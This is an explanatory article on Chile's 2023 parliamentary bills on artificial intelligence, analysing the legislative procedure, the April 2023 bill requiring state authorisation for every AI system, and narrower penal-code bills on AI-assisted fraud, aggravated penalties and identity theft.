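# Chile's parliamentary bills on artificial intelligence before the 2024 government bill

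## How Chile makes laws, and its AI policy before April 2023

In 2023 members of Chile's Congress introduced at least five bills on artificial intelligence (AI), when the government had none of its own. The broadest, Boletín 15869-19 of April 2023, would have required state authorisation for every AI system developed, sold or used in the country. Four others dealt with fraud, aggravated penalties, identity theft and mammograms. Congress later merged the April 2023 bill with a government bill of May 2024, and the merged bill is still not law. In November 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the idea of legislating and left the bill ready for the Senate floor, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*.

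(A *boletín* number is the file number of a bill. The digits after the hyphen show the subject area, 19 for science and technology, 07 for constitution and justice.)

Members of Congress wrote these bills, which explains much of what happened to them. Members can propose laws on fewer subjects than the President can, and they have weaker means of getting a bill to a vote.

### Motions and messages

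Congress has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. Under article 65 of the Constitution, as published by the Chamber of Deputies, a bill can start in either chamber. A bill from the President is called a message (*mensaje*), and one from members of Congress is called a motion (*moción*). No more than ten deputies or five senators may sign a motion. One signature is enough, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of a motion's support.

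Law 18.918, the organic law on Congress, sets out the detailed procedure. The Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados de Chile also publishes this law, in a text of December 2016. Authors file a motion in their own chamber, which considers it in the first constitutional stage. If that chamber approves the bill, the other chamber considers it in the second constitutional stage.

In each stage, a specialised committee carries out most of the work on a bill. These committees have five members in the Senate and 13 in the Chamber, according to Senado de Chile's guide *Proyecto de ley* (2024). The committee hears academics, specialists and civil society groups, then votes "in general", that is, on whether to legislate on the subject at all. It sends a first report to the floor, where members also vote in general. Members go through the articles one by one only after that, so a vote in general does not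 commit them to the bill's wording. The Senate committee's unanimous vote of November 2026 was a vote in general.

Amendments must relate directly to the bill's core ideas (*ideas matrices*), which Law 18.918 defines as the ideas in the original message or motion. Within that limit, a substitute amendment can replace the whole text of a bill while keeping its file. The science ministry was drafting one for the merged AI file in September 2026, according to *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026).

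If the second chamber changes the bill, the changes need the first chamber's approval. If the first chamber refuses, a mixed committee with equal numbers of deputies and senators looks for a compromise. A bill that both chambers approve goes to the President, who has thirty days to send it back with objections.

Most motions never get that far, and they can easily stall under the Chamber's rules. A committee has six months to debate a motion and vote on it in general, but the article specifies no consequence for missing the deadline (Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados de Chile, 2023). After a year without a decision, the committee may vote to archive the motion, but it needs the President's agreement to archive a message.

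The President can also speed up a bill. Under article 74 of the Constitution, only the President may attach an "urgency" to a bill, at any stage, and the chamber must then decide within thirty days at most. Law 18.918 has three grades: thirty days for a simple urgency, fifteen for *suma urgencia* and six for immediate discussion. Urgencies still pending lapse when the annual session period closes on 10 March. The President can attach an urgency to a motion, but a deputy has no equivalent way to speed up a bill that the government dislikes or has no time for.

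### What only the President may propose

Article 65 also reserves a list of subjects to the President. The ones that bear on AI regulation are these:

- the financial and budgetary administration of the state, including changes to the Budget Law;
- taxes of any kind, and exemptions from them;
- new public services and paid public posts, together with their abolition and the definition of their functions or powers;
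- pay and other benefits for public employees.

The list also includes public borrowing, collective bargaining, social security and the size of the armed forces. When the President makes proposals of this sort for services, posts, pay or spending, Congress may only accept, reduce or reject them.

This seriously limits anyone trying to regulate a technology by motion, because a regulatory law normally needs somebody to enforce it. Deputies can't create an AI agency or give it paid inspectors. They may not even be able to assign enforcement to an existing agency, since the reserved list covers the functions of public services as well as their creation. They can impose duties on private parties, define crimes and raise penalties. That may partly explain why three of the five bills of 2023 dealt with fraud, aggravated penalties and identity theft.

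The April 2023 bill partly fits these limits. In *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, the deputy Tomás Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023) proposed a National AI Commission within the science ministry whose members would receive no pay or other benefit. This respects the ban on creating paid posts. The bill complies less clearly with the ban on defining the powers of public services, because the commission would still have granted and refused authorisations, kept a public register and suspended systems after serious incidents. Lawyers could disagree about whether a commission of volunteers chaired by a minister counts as a "public service".

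Under the Chamber's rules, the floor may not receive a motion on a subject reserved to the President of the Republic. The Chamber's president declares such a motion inadmissible at the outset, though the deputies can vote to reconsider. Under Law 18.918, a committee may still declare a bill inadmissible after it passes this first check. The second chamber may also reject a bill's admissibility after the first has accepted it, and the question then goes to a mixed committee.

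Members also cannot add a reserved subject later by amendment. The same law bars them from filing such amendments even just to draw the President's attention to the idea. Flores (2022), in *La práctica parlamentaria reciente en el contexto de la iniciativa legislativa*, describes how either chamber may instead pass a resolution asking the President to send a bill on a reserved subject or to sponsor a motion already under discussion. Flores notes that no regulation governs this sponsorship, so it depends on the government's goodwill.

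### Merging bills

When several bills cover the same ground, Congress can process them as one file. Chileans call the merged bills *refundidos*. Article 17 A of Law 18.918 allows this only if the bills are in the same chamber, all are in the first constitutional stage, and their core ideas relate directly to each other. The committee proposes the merger, and the full chamber decides.

A bill's authors cannot veto a merger. The law provides only for consulting them "as far as possible". The conditions about place and stage also rule out some mergers that an outsider might expect. The Chamber could not merge a senators' motion waiting in the Senate with a message it was discussing, however similar the two were. A bill that has reached its second stage can no longer be merged with another.

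In July 2023, about three months after the April 2023 bill, the deputies amended article 7 of the Chamber's rules to make merging nearly automatic in one situation. If the President sends a bill on a matter that deputies have already covered, the two are now to be merged "in accordance with" article 17 A. The wording changed from "may" to "shall", but the committee still has to propose the merger and the floor still has to vote on it, because the new rule refers back to article 17 A and internal rules can't override an organic law. Still, the amendment gave deputies with an earlier motion a claim to have it included, ten months before the government's AI bill arrived.

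Article 17 A does not specify which of the merged bills serves as the basis for discussion, or require that any article of the others be kept. In practice, the committee and whoever files amendments decide the wording. A merger may still have one legal benefit for the bills' authors. Core ideas come from the original message or motion, so the ideas of every merged bill should count when a committee president decides whether an amendment is admissible. This is an inference from the two rules together, as neither states it explicitly.

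The article doesn't define the authors' standing either. They remain members of Congress with a vote and the right to file amendments, and they gain no special control over the joint text. A list of new laws from Minsegpres (2019), the ministry that handles the President's relations with Congress, includes Law 21.136 of 2019. It requires the decree promulgating a law to name the authors if the law began as a motion. Article 17 A doesn't explain how to apply that requirement to a file that is part motion and part message.

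### A strategy, a policy and a constitutional amendment

*Regulación de IA en Chile* (Álvarez and Mena, 2024) calls Boletín 15869-19 the first motion to regulate AI in the country, but the Senate had already been asking for a national approach to AI since 2019.

In September 2019 the Senate's Future Challenges Committee, then chaired by Senator Guido Girardi, issued a report with a working group made up mostly of academics. The subtitle of Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia artificial para Chile* (2019) spoke of the "urgency" of developing a strategy. Most of the report concerns Chile's limited capacity: too few researchers, weak training at every level from primary school upwards, and start-ups that mostly resold or reproduced foreign products. The report was more tentative on regulation, but it raised several concerns that recurred in the 2023 debate. It warned that AI could take over decisions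 about people, including decisions that people could make for themselves. It also warned that algorithms could discriminate without rules on the use of data, because data carry the biases of past human decisions, and that AI's need for data conflicts with privacy. The report called for a strategy that would lead to rules, but did not draft any.

The government was also working on AI policy. According to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), officials had found more than 30 AI-related initiatives already being designed or used across public services, and President Sebastián Piñera asked the science ministry for a national policy and an action plan. The ministry convened twelve experts in September 2019 and added two of the academics who had led the writing of the Senate report. More than 8,000 people took part in regional meetings, self-organised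 groups and online seminars, most of them in the seminars. In a public consultation, 209 people and organisations then commented on a draft.

The result was the National AI Policy, which the government approved by decree in September 2021 and published in the official gazette that December. It is a plan for what the state intends to do, with a committee of ministers in charge of carrying it out. Companies could ignore its principles without breaking the law. Lagomarsino and colleagues made this the main complaint of their preamble. They called the policy a great advance but said it lay outside the legal framework, and they wanted state bodies with powers to control, authorise and inspect.

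For a legal foundation they pointed instead to Law 21.383 of October 2021, which amended the Constitution to put scientific and technological development "at the service of people", with respect for life and for physical and mental integrity. The amendment also instructs the legislature to regulate the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using such technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. It is best known for this last part, on what many call neurorights.

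The wording covers science and technology in general and doesn't mention AI, but Lagomarsino and colleagues treated it as a guiding principle for their bill and for any later rules. That seems fair, though a duty to legislate on "requirements, conditions and restrictions" is compatible with almost any design, from banning a few uses to requiring a permit for everything. The deputies therefore had to look elsewhere for a design, and they took most of it from the European Union.

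### The European proposal of 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed an AI Act. Its central idea was to sort AI systems by the harm that their use could cause and to make the obligations heavier as the risk rose. The proposal had four levels:

- Unacceptable risk, which the act would ban. This covered subliminal manipulation that causes harm, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places.
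- High risk, which the act would allow under conditions. Examples were systems for hiring staff, grading students, scoring credit or controlling borders. Their providers would need risk management, data checks, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy.
- Limited risk, with duties of transparency. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- Minimal risk, which took in most systems and carried no new obligations.

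The classification depends more on what a system is for than on how it works, so the same face-matching software could be banned for one use and only classed as high-risk for another.

Lagomarsino and colleagues wrote that their bill was based on this European regulation. The deputies also wrote, mistakenly, that the EU had adopted it through its Parliament in 2021. In April 2023 the regulation was still a proposal under negotiation, and the EU did not adopt it until 2024, after substantial changes.

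The Chilean deputies also left out the draft's way of enforcing the categories. Under the Commission's proposal, most providers of high-risk systems would have assessed their own products against the rules before selling them, and authorities would have checked afterwards. Outside bodies would have assessed a few types of high-risk system, and minimal-risk systems would have needed no approval. The deputies added the requirement that a public body authorise every system in advance, whatever its risk.

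## The April 2023 bill: state authorisation for every AI system

Tomás Lagomarsino and seven other deputies filed Boletín 15869-19 on 24 April 2023. The bill has only 15 articles, most of which support the authorisation rule in article 6, which a National AI Commission would have applied.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica y las tecnologías conexas* (2023) lists six sponsors from five parties: Eric Aedo (Christian Democratic Party), Karen Medina and Rubén Darío Oyarzo (Partido de la Gente), Cosme Mellado (Radical Party), Marisela Santibáñez (Communist Party) and Nelson Venegas (Socialist Party). It also lists two independents, Lagomarsino and Erika Olivera.

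The Chamber sent the bill to its Future Committee, which handles science and technology. Aedo chaired the committee, and Lagomarsino, Olivera and Oyarzo also sat on it, so the bill's sponsors held four of the 13 seats. That probably helps explain why a deputies' motion got months of hearings.

In the preamble, the deputies cited three events from early 2023. A Colombian judge had relied on ChatGPT's answers in deciding a constitutional claim, Chile's public prosecutor had announced a system to find patterns in criminal records, and a Kuwaiti outlet had published a news programme with an AI-generated presenter. All three concern the use of AI, and the preamble contains little argument for controlling its development, which the bill also covered.

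The deputies wanted an area of "digital sovereignty" in which the Chilean state would settle the ethical and legal questions for itself. They also wrote that the rules should not unduly obstruct the technology or raise its cost disproportionately. Most criticism in Congress concerned whether requiring a permit for every AI system could meet that aim.

### The hearings

About 100 experts spoke to the committee over eight months, according to the science minister Aisén Etcheverry's slides, *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Two of them disagreed about the Commission. Gonzalo Acuña, who researches neural networks at the University of Santiago, went through the bill article by article on 27 September 2023 and recommended abolishing the Commission. María Paz Hermosilla, who directs GobLab, a laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez that studies the state's use of data,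 asked on 16 October for a Commission with proper resources.

A study summarised in Big Data & Society (2025) gives some reason for caution about expert opinion in Chile's AI law-making. Many technical experts had dual affiliations that often brought in corporate interests, and participants tended to hold similar views. But readers don't have to take most of Acuña's objections on trust, because they can check them against the bill's articles.

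### What counts as AI

Article 1 states the bill's purpose, a legal framework for AI that protects fundamental rights. Article 2 defines an AI system as software that somebody develops with one or more of these techniques:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- methods based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems;
- statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation.

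The deputies took this list almost word for word from an annex to the European proposal of 2021, but they left out the other half of the European definition, which also required software to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. Diez Ringele (2024) quotes the full wording in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, though he attributes it to a resolution of the European Parliament.

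Without that half of the definition, only the technique determines whether a system counts as AI. A program that fits a trend line to sales figures would count because it uses a statistical method, and a delivery-route planner would count because it uses search and optimisation. In *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), Acuña objected that article 2 would cover even a system built only with statistical tools. He also thought a fixed list of current techniques was poorly suited to a fast-changing field, although the deputies had hoped for a definition that would last.

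The European wording would have let in much of the same software, but the harmless programs would have needed no permit there.

The definitions of developers, providers and users are just as broad. A "developer" is anyone who develops an AI system, a "provider" is anyone who seeks to sell or distribute one, even free of charge, and a "user" is anyone who uses one. The European proposal exempted personal, non-professional use, but the Chilean bill does not. Read literally, it would require a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe to get authorisation, which the sponsors are unlikely to have intended.

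Acuña pointed out that a student whose final-year project involved AI would also count as a developer. He proposed limiting "development" to organisations that put systems into productive operation. The universities' own ethics committees, with suitable instructions and funding, could review university prototypes, which researchers test under controlled conditions. This would solve the problem with student projects, but the list of techniques would still be too broad.

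The consultant Alejandro Barros raised similar doubts in his October 2023 slides, *Regulando la IA*, calling article 2 so imprecise that it was unworkable (Barros, 2023). Barros, who also works as a court expert, opened with a question a court had asked him, which was whether the device in a picture was a computer.

### Banned systems and the police exceptions

Article 3 has the same four bans as the European proposal. One covers remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. The deputies changed this ban considerably, widening both the ban and its exceptions.

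| | European proposal of 2021 | April 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey the ban | Law enforcement | Everyone |
| What it covers | Live identification | Live identification and later identification from recordings |
| Suspects the police may look for | Those suspected of offences on the European arrest warrant list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years | Those suspected of any offence in the Penal Code |
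| Permission | A court or an independent authority, afterwards in urgent cases | A court order in every case |

Both texts also allow searches for victims and missing children, and the prevention of a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. The Chilean exception for suspects is much wider than the European one. Shoplifting is in the Penal Code, so a court could have approved face recognition in a public square to find a shoplifter. Drug trafficking is on the European list, but in Chile it is in a separate law, so the exception would not have covered it. Defining the exception by a minimum penalty would have avoided both results.

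The bill does have tighter controls on who may use the exceptions. Only Chile's two police forces, Carabineros and the Policía de Investigaciones, could use them, and the text has no shortcut for emergencies.

### The eleven high-risk uses

Under article 4, a system is high-risk if its makers intend it for any of these uses:

1. remote biometric identification in private spaces;
2. managing the supply of water, electricity and gas;
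3. deciding admission to schools and assessing students;
4. selecting and hiring staff;
5. assigning tasks to workers and monitoring their performance and conduct;
6. assessing people for public benefits and services;
7. credit scoring;
8. emergencies and disasters, such as deciding where to send ambulances first;
9. predicting who will commit a crime, reoffend or become a victim;
10. investigating and interpreting facts that may amount to a crime, in the context of a trial;
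11. managing migration, asylum and borders.

The list closely follows the European one, with some gaps. The European proposal treated all remote biometric identification of people as high-risk, while the first item on the Chilean list covers only private spaces. The list therefore omits police face recognition in the street under a court order. It also omits medical diagnosis. The European proposal dealt with much medical AI through existing product-safety laws on medical devices, and the deputies did not copy that part. The Chilean text is broader on utilities, since the European one covered only safety components.

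The list's final clause adds any system whose risk to health, safety or fundamental rights equals or exceeds that of the listed uses. The European proposal contained a similar test, but as a guide for the European Commission when it added uses to the list. The Chilean bill applies the test directly to each system, so a company could not be certain of its system's category until the National AI Commission had ruled.

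### A commission without members

The unpaid commission in the science ministry comes from an earlier version of the *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. The minister would have chaired it and appointed six other members: two recommended by the Chamber's science committee, two by the Senate's, and two by the council of university rectors.

The deputies took all of this out before they filed the bill. They explained in the preamble to the filed *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* that they had dropped the link to the ministry and the rules on membership to keep the bill admissible, since only the President may propose new public services. They also removed the clause on pay. In June 2023, Pulso Legislativo FADMED and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *Chile takes first steps towards regulation of artificial intelligence*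 (2023), were still describing the earlier version, with a commission under the ministry.

Article 5 of the filed bill gives the Commission five tasks: ruling on applications, recommending better rules, writing an annual report, keeping a register and ruling on incidents. But the bill does not create the Commission, give it members or fund it. The government would have had to do this through an amendment or a separate law. If the government had declined, article 6 would still have required a permit, but nobody could have issued one.

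Acuña thought even a functioning Commission would have struggled. Companies improve their models and data all the time, and if the Commission had to approve every change, it would be reviewing the same product every week or month. He also doubted that it could ever acquire the skills to judge the enormous systems from abroad. Barros likewise found that the bill did not account for the work of having a committee of experts review every AI project in the country, or for the fact that many platforms are international and only their use is local.

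In *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile*, Hermosilla viewed the idea more favourably. She agreed with Claudia López of the Federico Santa María Technical University, who had earlier said that the Commission should have resources and draw on several disciplines. Both also saw evidence that some AI systems systematically harm vulnerable groups. That is a good reason to have somebody check risky systems, but not every piece of software.

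### Prior authorisation

Article 6 requires developers, providers and users to apply for authorisation before they start, and to attach all the technical documentation the Commission needs to assess the risk. This is awkward for developers because most of that documentation does not exist until they have built something. Barros singled out the requirement to seek permission before development as a defect.

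The Commission then has 60 calendar days to approve the application, reject it or send comments. An applicant who receives comments has 30 days to answer, and the Commission has another 30 to decide. A certificate lasts five years, which Acuña thought far too long because the system would probably be obsolete by then. Any substantial change to the system requires a new application, but no article defines "substantial".

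Article 7 lets the Commission test systems by feeding them data and putting them in particular situations, and it binds everyone involved to confidentiality. Article 8 requires the Commission to refuse systems of unacceptable risk. The bill gives no grounds for refusing systems that are neither banned nor high-risk, which supports Barros's warning that the vague wording of article 6 could lead to arbitrary decisions.

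High-risk systems have to meet nine conditions in article 9 first. Applicants need:

- a plan for managing risks, and another for finding bias and gaps in the input data;
- a way to ensure that input data are relevant to the system's purpose;
- automatic logs, a quality-management system and instructions for use;
- effective human oversight, including a button to start, interrupt and switch off the system;
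- proof of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and of resistance to tampering.

Most of this also comes from the European proposal, which, however, accepted "a similar procedure" in place of a stop button.

### An example: software that screens CVs

Suppose a small firm in Santiago wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain wants to use it. The tool is high-risk because it falls under hiring, the fourth item of article 4.

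The firm must apply before it starts developing the tool. It also needs permission to sell the tool, and the supermarket needs permission to use it. The bill does not specify whether they could apply jointly. If the Commission has comments and everyone uses the full time, a single application takes 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 days. It could take longer, because the article specifies calendar days only for the first period.

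Once the firm has met the nine conditions, it gets a five-year certificate. A year later it retrains the tool on new CVs, and the rankings shift. If that counts as a substantial change, the firm and the supermarket must both apply again. Under the European proposal, changes that a provider had planned and declared at the first assessment did not count as substantial. The Chilean bill has no such exception, so a cautious firm would either apply again after each retraining or stop improving the tool.

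If the supermarket skipped its application, it would face a fine of 200 UTM. At the October 2026 value of 72,151 pesos per UTM, shown on BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026), the fine comes to 14,430,200 pesos, or about US$14,600. A supermarket chain might well accept that as a cost of doing business, but it would hurt the small firm.

Acuña feared that delays of three to six months would let foreign competitors take the market, and that a start-up might leave Chile. The argument about competitors is weaker for local customers, because foreign companies would have needed the same permit to sell in Chile. But they could have developed their products abroad without one, while a firm in Santiago could not lawfully have begun development until its permit was granted.

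### Disclosure, incidents and the register

Article 10 applies regardless of risk. People must know when they are interacting with an AI system, and anyone who produces realistic artificial images, sound or video must take steps to make their origin known. These duties don't depend on a permit and could have worked without the Commission.

Under article 11, developers, providers and users must also report every serious incident or malfunction. A serious incident is one that causes or could cause death, grave damage to health, property or the environment, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill does not define "malfunction". After a report, the Commission must inform everyone of a temporary suspension of the system, and it has 15 days to lift the suspension or withdraw the authorisation.

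This rule allows no judgement at the start. If one fire service reported a minor fault in its dispatch software, every other service with the same software would have to stop using it, possibly for two weeks, even where stopping was more dangerous than the fault. The rule would also give companies a strong motive not to report small problems.

Article 12 requires a system for filing applications and reports, and article 13 requires a public register of both. The register would include refusals and the Commission's decision on each incident. Hermosilla's evidence shows why this could have been useful. In a study of algorithms in Chile's public sector, about 80% of the systems the researchers detected were opaque, and 78.3% of responses reported the use of personal data. But a register could work without prior authorisation if there were a duty to declare each system.

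### Fines and prison

Article 14 sets a fine of 200 UTM for any breach, whether the offender is a student or a multinational. Those who fail to report a serious incident, or who give false, incomplete or misleading information, are fined 400 UTM and lose their authorisation. The article does not specify who imposes the fine.

Article 15 is far harsher. Anyone who develops, distributes, sells or uses a system of unacceptable risk faces *presidio mayor en su grado mínimo*, a prison term of five years and one day to ten years. The article requires neither harm nor a particular intent. Barros called these penalties disproportionate. That seems right for users, since a shop employee who ran a banned face-recognition system would face the same sentencing range as the company director who ordered it.

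Acuña approved of the bill's aim of preventing and punishing misuse, but he wanted Congress to define the offences properly, drop the Commission and punish people after real harm had occurred and been reported. He also wanted a law that promoted the technology, and AI teaching at every level of education so that people could protect themselves.

His method costs less and would spare the student and the statistician from seeking authorisation. It works well when victims know that something has harmed them, as with fraud, but not for the CV tool. An applicant whom the software ranks low because of her age or neighbourhood receives a rejection and doesn't know there is anything to report. Hermosilla's proposals deal better with such cases because they would require organisations to identify and reduce the risks of their systems, answer for the effects, and measure statistical fairness wherever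 a system affects people.

### Subjects without an article

The bill's title covers robotics and "related technologies", but, as Barros noted, none of the articles mentions robots. In the preamble, the deputies also undertook to regulate civil liability and intellectual property, but no article specifies who must compensate a person injured by an AI system. The government's 2024 bill would address that question in an article that Diez Ringele examines. Intellectual property comes up only in the confidentiality rule of article 7, which protects applicants' secrets. The deputies had also said they wanted to protect the work of artists and authors, but the bill contains no specific provision for them.

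The preamble also lists the protection of consumers and personal data. The articles define biometric data and provide for a bias check in high-risk systems, but they give individuals no right to see, question or challenge an automated decision. Hermosilla therefore thought Congress should prioritise reform of the data protection law. She said the reform would oblige organisations to disclose automated decisions and to assess the impact of their data processing in several kinds of case. It would also let people object to such decisions and obtain an explanation, so the rejected job applicant could have asked the supermarket for its reasons.

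## Four narrower bills of 2023: fraud, aggravated penalties, identity theft and mammograms

Álvarez and Mena found that only five bills in Chile's Congress named AI in their titles at the end of 2023, and that none had advanced by the first half of 2024. One was the April 2023 bill. Three others would have changed the Penal Code, and the fifth would have allowed AI to analyse mammograms.

Their timeline shows no new motion between October 2023 and the government bill of 7 May 2024. It identifies bills by title, so it could miss a motion that dealt with AI under another name. According to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), none of the four narrower bills had joined the merged AI file by December 2025, when it still held only the April bill and the government's.

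The emphasis on punishment is common in Latin America. Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, counted 193 AI bills in 13 countries between January 2021 and mid-September 2025. More than half aimed mainly at control, chiefly through new crimes, aggravated penalties and general frameworks inspired by the EU's AI Act. Niubox, the consultancy behind the report, calls this tendency "technopanic" and fears that it will hold back innovation. That fear seems misplaced for Chile's three criminal bills, which would have put no duties on honest developers. A more serious concern is that they might have changed little.

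### Fraud: Boletín 15935-07

Nine deputies filed this bill on 15 May 2023, three weeks after the April bill. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Modifica el Código Penal para sancionar el mal uso de la inteligencia* (2023) lists them. Aedo, Lagomarsino, Medina, Olivera and Oyarzo had also signed the April bill. The other four were Daniel Lilayu of the right-wing UDI, Gaspar Rivas of the Partido de la Gente, and the independents Joanna Pérez and Francisco Pulgar.

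The Chamber sent the bill to its Future Committee, with the constitution and justice committee to follow. Six of the nine sponsors sat on the Future Committee, one short of a majority of its members, but on 28 June the bill was not on the committee's agenda for the coming weeks.

The sponsors wanted to open a debate about crimes committed with the help of AI, and even about the criminal liability of AI systems themselves. For this they looked to a 2017 resolution of the European Parliament on "electronic persons". (The resolution only asked the European Commission to consider such a status, and it concerned compensation for damage, not crime.) Nothing in the bill's text makes a machine liable. Its single article makes three changes to the Penal Code:

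- Article 468, on fraud by deceit, gains the words "artificial intelligence, similar technologies" in its list of deceits.
- Article 469, on aggravated forms of fraud, gains an item for people who commit fraud by means such as AI.
- Article 469 gains another item for people who make, program or use an AI or "analogous technology" in order to defraud somebody.

The insertion in article 468 is badly placed. The new words follow *aparentando* ("feigning"), which governs a list of imaginary things such as goods, credit or a company. Read literally, the bill would punish people who pretend to have AI, such as a seller who passes off a call centre as a chatbot, but not people who use AI to deceive. A court would probably not read it that way, because the bill's title refers to the misuse of AI.

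The changes also conflict with each other, because the bill puts fraud with AI under both Article 468 and Article 469 and doesn't specify which should prevail. Article 468 carries the ordinary penalties for fraud, which rise with the victim's loss. Article 469 imposes the maximum of those penalties on particular offenders, such as jewellers who falsify the quality of their goods and traders who use false weights.

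Only the item on making or programming an AI really extends the law. A person could commit this offence by building a tool for fraud, before contacting any victim. But the penalties depend on the amount of the fraud, so a court would have no obvious penalty to impose if nobody had lost anything.

### Aggravated penalties: Boletín 16021-07

In June 2023 Senators Pugh, Ebensperger, Órdenes, Rincón and Galilea proposed a much shorter change. Their bill, *Modifica el Código Penal, para incorporar, como circunstancia agravante de la responsabilidad*, would add a 23rd item to article 12 of the Penal Code, which lists aggravating circumstances. The full text of the new item is "committing the crime through the use or by means of artificial intelligence".

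An aggravating circumstance usually pushes the penalty towards the upper part of the range the law already allows, unless a mitigating circumstance offsets it. It does not create a new crime. The senators' version would apply to all crimes, while the deputies' bill dealt only with fraud.

The senators argued that a single framework for AI would be difficult because the technology was advancing quickly and had uses in many fields. The law would probably have to take each area separately, and for the moment, they wrote, there was "a sort of impossibility" of regulating AI as a whole. They therefore wanted Congress to start with the most essential matter, people's rights, which they proposed to protect by deterring criminals.

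The deputies had attempted such a general law a few weeks earlier, though the senators did not mention it. The senators' main foreign example does not support their argument either. They presented a European Parliament vote of 11 May 2023 as a case of separate rules for ChatGPT, but in the same preamble they described the European draft as a comprehensive legal framework. The second description was correct. The EU was still working on its draft, but it was the kind of general law the senators considered impossible.

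The April bill, which put border control and sales statistics under the same permit rule, would have supported their argument better. It is good evidence that a general law was hard to draft in 2023, but not that drafting one was impossible.

Starting with rights is sensible, but an aggravating circumstance protects them only when somebody has committed a crime. It would not help a job applicant whom a CV tool ranks unfairly, since that is not normally a crime. The April bill at least required a check for bias. Five deputies signed both the April bill and the fraud bill, so they evidently saw no need to choose between a general law and a criminal one.

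### Identity theft: Boletín 16112-07

The July 2023 bill would amend the Penal Code on the crime of usurping identity "in the context of" AI use, according to the title Álvarez and Mena give. Article 214 of the code already punishes anyone who usurps another person's name.

Members of Congress had complained about the limits of article 214 before AI became the issue. Senator Keitel (2022), in *Modifica diversos cuerpos legales, en materia de tipificación y penas*, argued that the article defined a generic offence that did not cover impersonation on social networks. The bill, which did not mention AI, sought to punish people who take over somebody's email or social media account, whether or not they mean to harm anyone.

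AI makes the word "name" harder to apply, because a program can copy a person's face or voice without anyone giving a name. A special offence for AI could close this gap, but so could an offence of impersonating a real person by any means. The broader offence would also cover a skilled human mimic, and courts would not have to decide what counts as AI.

### A fraud with a cloned voice

El Mercurio (2023) quoted a specialist who said that phone scams using cloned voices were already increasing in late 2023. The newspaper also explained that a cloned voice can be more accurate when more recordings of the person are online.

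Suppose a fraudster copies a student's voice from videos on social media and phones his mother. She thinks she hears her son say that he has had an accident and needs two million pesos, so she transfers the money.

A call like this with a cloned voice is already fraud under Article 468, which covers anyone who defrauds another person by using a false name or "any other similar deceit", whatever the technique. Article 214 might also apply if the caller used the son's name. Computer fraud under Law 21.459 of 2022 fits less well because it punishes the manipulation of computer systems rather than people. It might apply if the cloned voice had got past a bank's automatic voice check.

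A court could therefore convict the caller without the deputies' bill. The bill could raise the penalty through article 469, and it would let a prosecutor charge someone who built the voice clone for the fraud but never made the call. The senators' bill would leave the offence as it is and add an aggravating circumstance. The effect of the July bill would depend on whether its offence covered a copied voice as well as a usurped name.

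If Congress had passed more than one of these bills, a court might have been tempted to count the use of AI twice. Article 63 of the Penal Code limits this. An aggravating circumstance does not raise the penalty if the law has already mentioned it in describing and punishing the crime, or if nobody could commit the crime without it. For the cloned voice, the results would be as follows:

- **With the senators' bill alone**, the use of AI counts once, as an aggravating circumstance. The present fraud articles don't mention AI, and people can commit fraud without it, so article 63 is no obstacle.
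- **With the deputies' bill alone**, it counts once, through the maximum penalty in article 469.
- **With both bills**, it should still count only once. Article 469 would name AI as a means of fraud, and article 63 would then stop the court from adding the senators' aggravating circumstance.

A prosecutor probably could not avoid this last result by charging the caller under article 468, as "any other similar deceit", and adding the aggravating circumstance, because the deputies' version of article 468 also mentions AI.

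With the identity-theft bill, a court could find that one phone call amounts to two crimes. Article 63 would not prevent this, because it deals with aggravating circumstances. Article 75 applies when a single act constitutes two crimes, or when one crime is the necessary means of committing the other. The court then imposes only the higher penalty for the more serious crime, so the caller would be unlikely to serve two sentences.

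Neither the deputies' bill nor the senators' defines AI. This hardly matters for the phone call, since voice cloning would count as AI under any usual definition, but it matters a great deal in other cases. The senators quoted two definitions in their preamble but put neither in the article, and they gave route recommendations as an everyday example of AI. On that view, a burglar who used a navigation app to find the house might have committed the burglary "through the use" of AI, even though nobody would think the app made the burglary worse.

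What counts as AI also changes over time. Diez Ringele (2026), in *Deepfakes, inteligencia artificial generativa y derecho a la integridad digital*, notes that people once regarded spam filters, machine translation and search engines as AI and now see them as ordinary technology. A foreign fraudster who translates his emails by machine might get a longer sentence only if the judge still regards machine translation as AI.

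The deputies' phrases "similar technologies" and "analogous technology" make this worse. Chile's Constitution requires a criminal law to expressly describe the conduct it punishes. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether a fraudster who splices old recordings by hand is using a technology analogous to AI. Borrowing the April bill's definition would not have helped much, because it covered ordinary statistical software.

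Proving that the caller used AI can also be difficult. The mother may have no recording of the call, and the caller may simply have been good at imitating her son. Ordinary fraud does not require this proof, so a prosecutor with weak evidence of AI use would do better to charge ordinary fraud than to rely on either bill.

Existing law has larger gaps when a cloned voice humiliates someone but causes no financial loss. Diez Ringele cites a study by Jabbaz (2025), which found the existing crimes of insult and invasion of privacy insufficient because they require a real recording or are ambiguous about synthetic material. The University of Chile thesis *Deepfakes en Chile* calls the pending bills fragmented and inconsistent, and recommends a separate crime of manipulating a person's digital identity.

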